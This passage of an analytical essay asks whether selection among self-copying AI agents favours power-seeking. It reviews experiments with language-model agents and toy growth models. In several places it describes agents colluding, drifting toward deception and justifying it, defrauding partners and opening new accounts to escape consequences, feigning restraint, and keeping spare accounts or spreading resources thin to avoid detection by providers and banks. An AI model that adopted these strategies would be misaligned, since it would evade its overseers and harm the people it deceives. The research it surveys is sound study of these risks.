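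Reserves may also attract providers' attention. If providers search for agents with many accounts, and this cuts the gatherer's survival in harsh conditions from 85 to below 64 per cent, the gatherer falls behind in those conditions too.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows why a lineage may do best with a mixture of behaviours. In its model, every copy of an agent chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two, and copies that chose the other leave no descendants. A lineage whose copies always choose the task therefore dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. If the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time, long-run growth is highest when 80 per cent of the copies choose the task and the rest follow the rule.

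The same reasoning applies if the choice is between grabbing resources and holding back. Suppose grabbing pays in 80 per cent of generations, but 95 per cent of a lineage's copies grab. By the formula that Brennan and colleagues derive for lost growth, where p is how often grabbing pays and f is how often copies grab,

loss = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)) ≈ 0.14

so the lineage grows about 13 per cent less per generation than the best mixture would. The result relies on every copy facing the same conditions at once and on the wrong choice being fatal. Copies on different networks would not all fail together, which would weaken the case for a mixture.

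### Selection experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have begun to put language-model agents under selection directly. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test. Each population had 20 agents, which all used the same Claude model and differed only in their standing instructions. Each agent earned 100 units of currency for answering an arithmetic problem. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions. Nobody told the agents how they earned money or that they could go bankrupt.

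One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. Another market did not fine wrong answers but charged agents one unit for each token (a small piece of text) they wrote. Accuracy there fell from 37 to 10 per cent, because agents that wrote out their working were more accurate but cost more to run. Agents with instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" took over. In eight of this market's ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

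In a third group, which had no market, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the rewriting itself tended to add detail. The comparison shows that selection caused the fall in accuracy, since rewriting alone, if anything, raised accuracy.

Accuracy fell, although nothing penalised it, because it was closely correlated with the amount of text (0.82 across agents). As a rough rule, selection that shifts one inherited trait by one standard deviation shifts a linked trait by the correlation between them, here 0.82 standard deviations. Power-seeking could spread in the same way. If its correlation with skill at earning money were 0.3, selection that raised earning skill by two standard deviations would also raise power-seeking by about 0.6 standard deviations, even if power-seeking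 had no effect on survival. Nobody has measured that correlation, and it could be negative.

Selection can also favour the exploitation of others directly. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The players were two copies each of ten fixed strategies, a Google Gemini model and an OpenAI model. After each of several phases, the number of copies of each player changed roughly in proportion to

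(its average score / the average across strategies)²

so a player that scored 20 per cent above average grew by about 44 per cent.

The main difference between the tournaments was the chance that a game would end after each round. The table shows the expected scores against an opponent that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, alongside what happened to the newer models. The expected scores do not account for the cap of 30 rounds.

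| Chance of ending each round | Expected score from always cooperating | Expected score from always defecting | Final number of Gemini agents, out of 24 | Final number of OpenAI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 16 | 0 |

Selection favoured Gemini's tendency to defect only when games were short. In the shortest games, Gemini cooperated 2 per cent of the time and took over most of the population, while the OpenAI model cooperated 96 per cent of the time and died out. In the tournament with the longest games, Gemini cooperated 85 per cent of the time.

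Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now old, and told the models to maximise their score, so the arithmetic is more reliable than the results for particular models. It suggests that exploitation spreads most easily when agents rarely meet the same partner twice. An agent that can open a new account after each fraud makes every encounter a short game, even if its victims stay in business for years.

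The same selection rule can lead to different results with different models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents decide how much of a resource to give to others, who received twice that amount. After each generation, the richer half of the 12 agents survived, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but wealth fell in all five with GPT-4o.

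Initial generosity also seemed to matter. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, agents gave away 50 to 54 per cent on average in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, this difference falls under imperfect inheritance, not selection, so selection may explain only part of the result.

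Aggression can also vary without any change in the agents. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of actions when agents competed to survive, but disappeared when every agent survived and they competed for mates. The agents were not told how to behave, so the difference reflects how the model responded to each setting. An increase in attacks among real agents could therefore mean that conditions had become harsher, rather than that aggressive lineages had displaced peaceful ones.

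### Agents that change through experience

Power-seeking could also spread among agents that nobody copies or removes. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would abandon their trained behaviour once they saw that breaking a rule benefited them. In one game, eight agents chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent. If too few did, each colluder lost 20 per cent, while the others' capital stayed the same. Over many rounds, collusion increases a colluder's capital only if it succeeds more than about 55 per cent of the time.

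Han and colleagues trained some of the agents not to collude. When success required four colluders, the collusion rate was 77 per cent without this training and 57 or 36 per cent with it, depending on the method. But each agent could see what the others had done and earned. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion increased over the next rounds. When success required six or eight, early failures often drove collusion almost to zero. This pattern resembled an Allee threshold, the size below which a population tends to shrink.

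These agents learned from a shared history over only three rounds, and none left more descendants than the others. But if they had passed on notes about what worked, later agents could have started out willing to collude. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found a similar drift among agents that competed for contracts and revised their own strategies. They became more deceptive even where honest strategies could still succeed, and they increasingly justified their deception.

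Agents that redesign themselves could make such changes much faster than selection does. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares lineages that change only by selection with lineages whose agents also generate several new versions of themselves and keep the best. The second kind adapts faster when learning works well enough. But if the agents judge the new versions by the wrong standard, trying more versions takes them towards the wrong target sooner.

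An agent that judged its successors by how many accounts they held, for instance, might produce increasingly acquisitive ones, even if extra accounts made them easier to catch. In the model, selection eventually corrects such errors because it depends on which agents actually persist and spread, but this can take a long time. Power-seeking could therefore become common for a while even where it makes agents less likely to persist.

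### Whether power helps in most environments

A different reason to expect power-seeking comes from theorems about goals that are meant to make instrumental convergence precise. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) examines two of them. He says the best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, relies on counting possible goals. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, three out of four possible goals favour carrying on.

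Thorstad shows that the result depends heavily on how states are counted. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. With 100 such states and the same three alternatives, 97 per cent of possible goals would favour Dreamland. If a sensible agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. If it would prefer Dreamland, developers could easily make it harmless by offering it Dreamland.

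Thorstad also objects that the theorems treat goals as if nobody had chosen them, although developers design AI systems and can test them. An agent may also want some power without wanting much. Thorstad, for example, wants to be paid every month but would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues suggest that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but this is a conjecture that goes beyond what they proved.

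The argument from selection avoids some of these objections because it depends on how many descendants agents leave, not on how many goals they might have had. If people stopped choosing which agents to copy, developers' intentions would have less influence over which traits spread, although they would still shape the traits that agents started with. But the objection about degree still applies, since a trait can help in small amounts and harm in large ones.

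To see how, suppose an agent with a single account has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a generation, and each spare account halves its chance of failure. Maintaining each spare account costs it 10 per cent of its copies. Compared with an agent that always survived and paid nothing for spare accounts, its growth is

0.9^k × (1 − 0.5^(k+1))

where k is the number of spare accounts. This is 0.50 with no spare accounts, 0.68 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.68 with three. Selection favours two spare accounts. With ten, the figure is 0.35, so the agent would do worse than with none. An agent with two spare accounts is seeking some power by most definitions, but it is a long way from disempowering humanity.

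Capable agents may gain from power in more environments than organisms do. A tree can't trade spare nitrogen for light, and a lion that holds twice as much territory has to patrol all of it. An agent can use money to buy computing power, specialist help or access to another system, and it can store money at almost no cost. It could also notice when a show of restraint would serve it better. Extra resources could therefore help it against many different defences, including some it has never encountered.

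Reducing the number of copies an agent gives up for each spare account would not by itself lead to unlimited accumulation. If each account reduced the agent's copies by 1 per cent instead of 10, the best number of accounts would rise only from two to five, because each additional account adds less protection than the one before. The argument for unlimited accumulation is much stronger if resources help an agent get more resources. An agent whose savings earned more than they cost to hold would gain both copies and protection by saving more, and the formula would no longer set a limit. In the Polish experiment and OpenLife, agents earned far less than they spent, so there is no sign yet that their savings could sustain this kind of growth.

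People's responses could also limit how far selection favours power-seeking. American banks, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000, and cloud providers are more likely to look into a customer that suddenly rents a thousand servers than one that rents two. One agent with $1 million would therefore attract attention that ten thousand agents with $100 each might avoid. Selection would then favour many agents with modest resources over a few powerful ones, even if all of them could use the money equally well.
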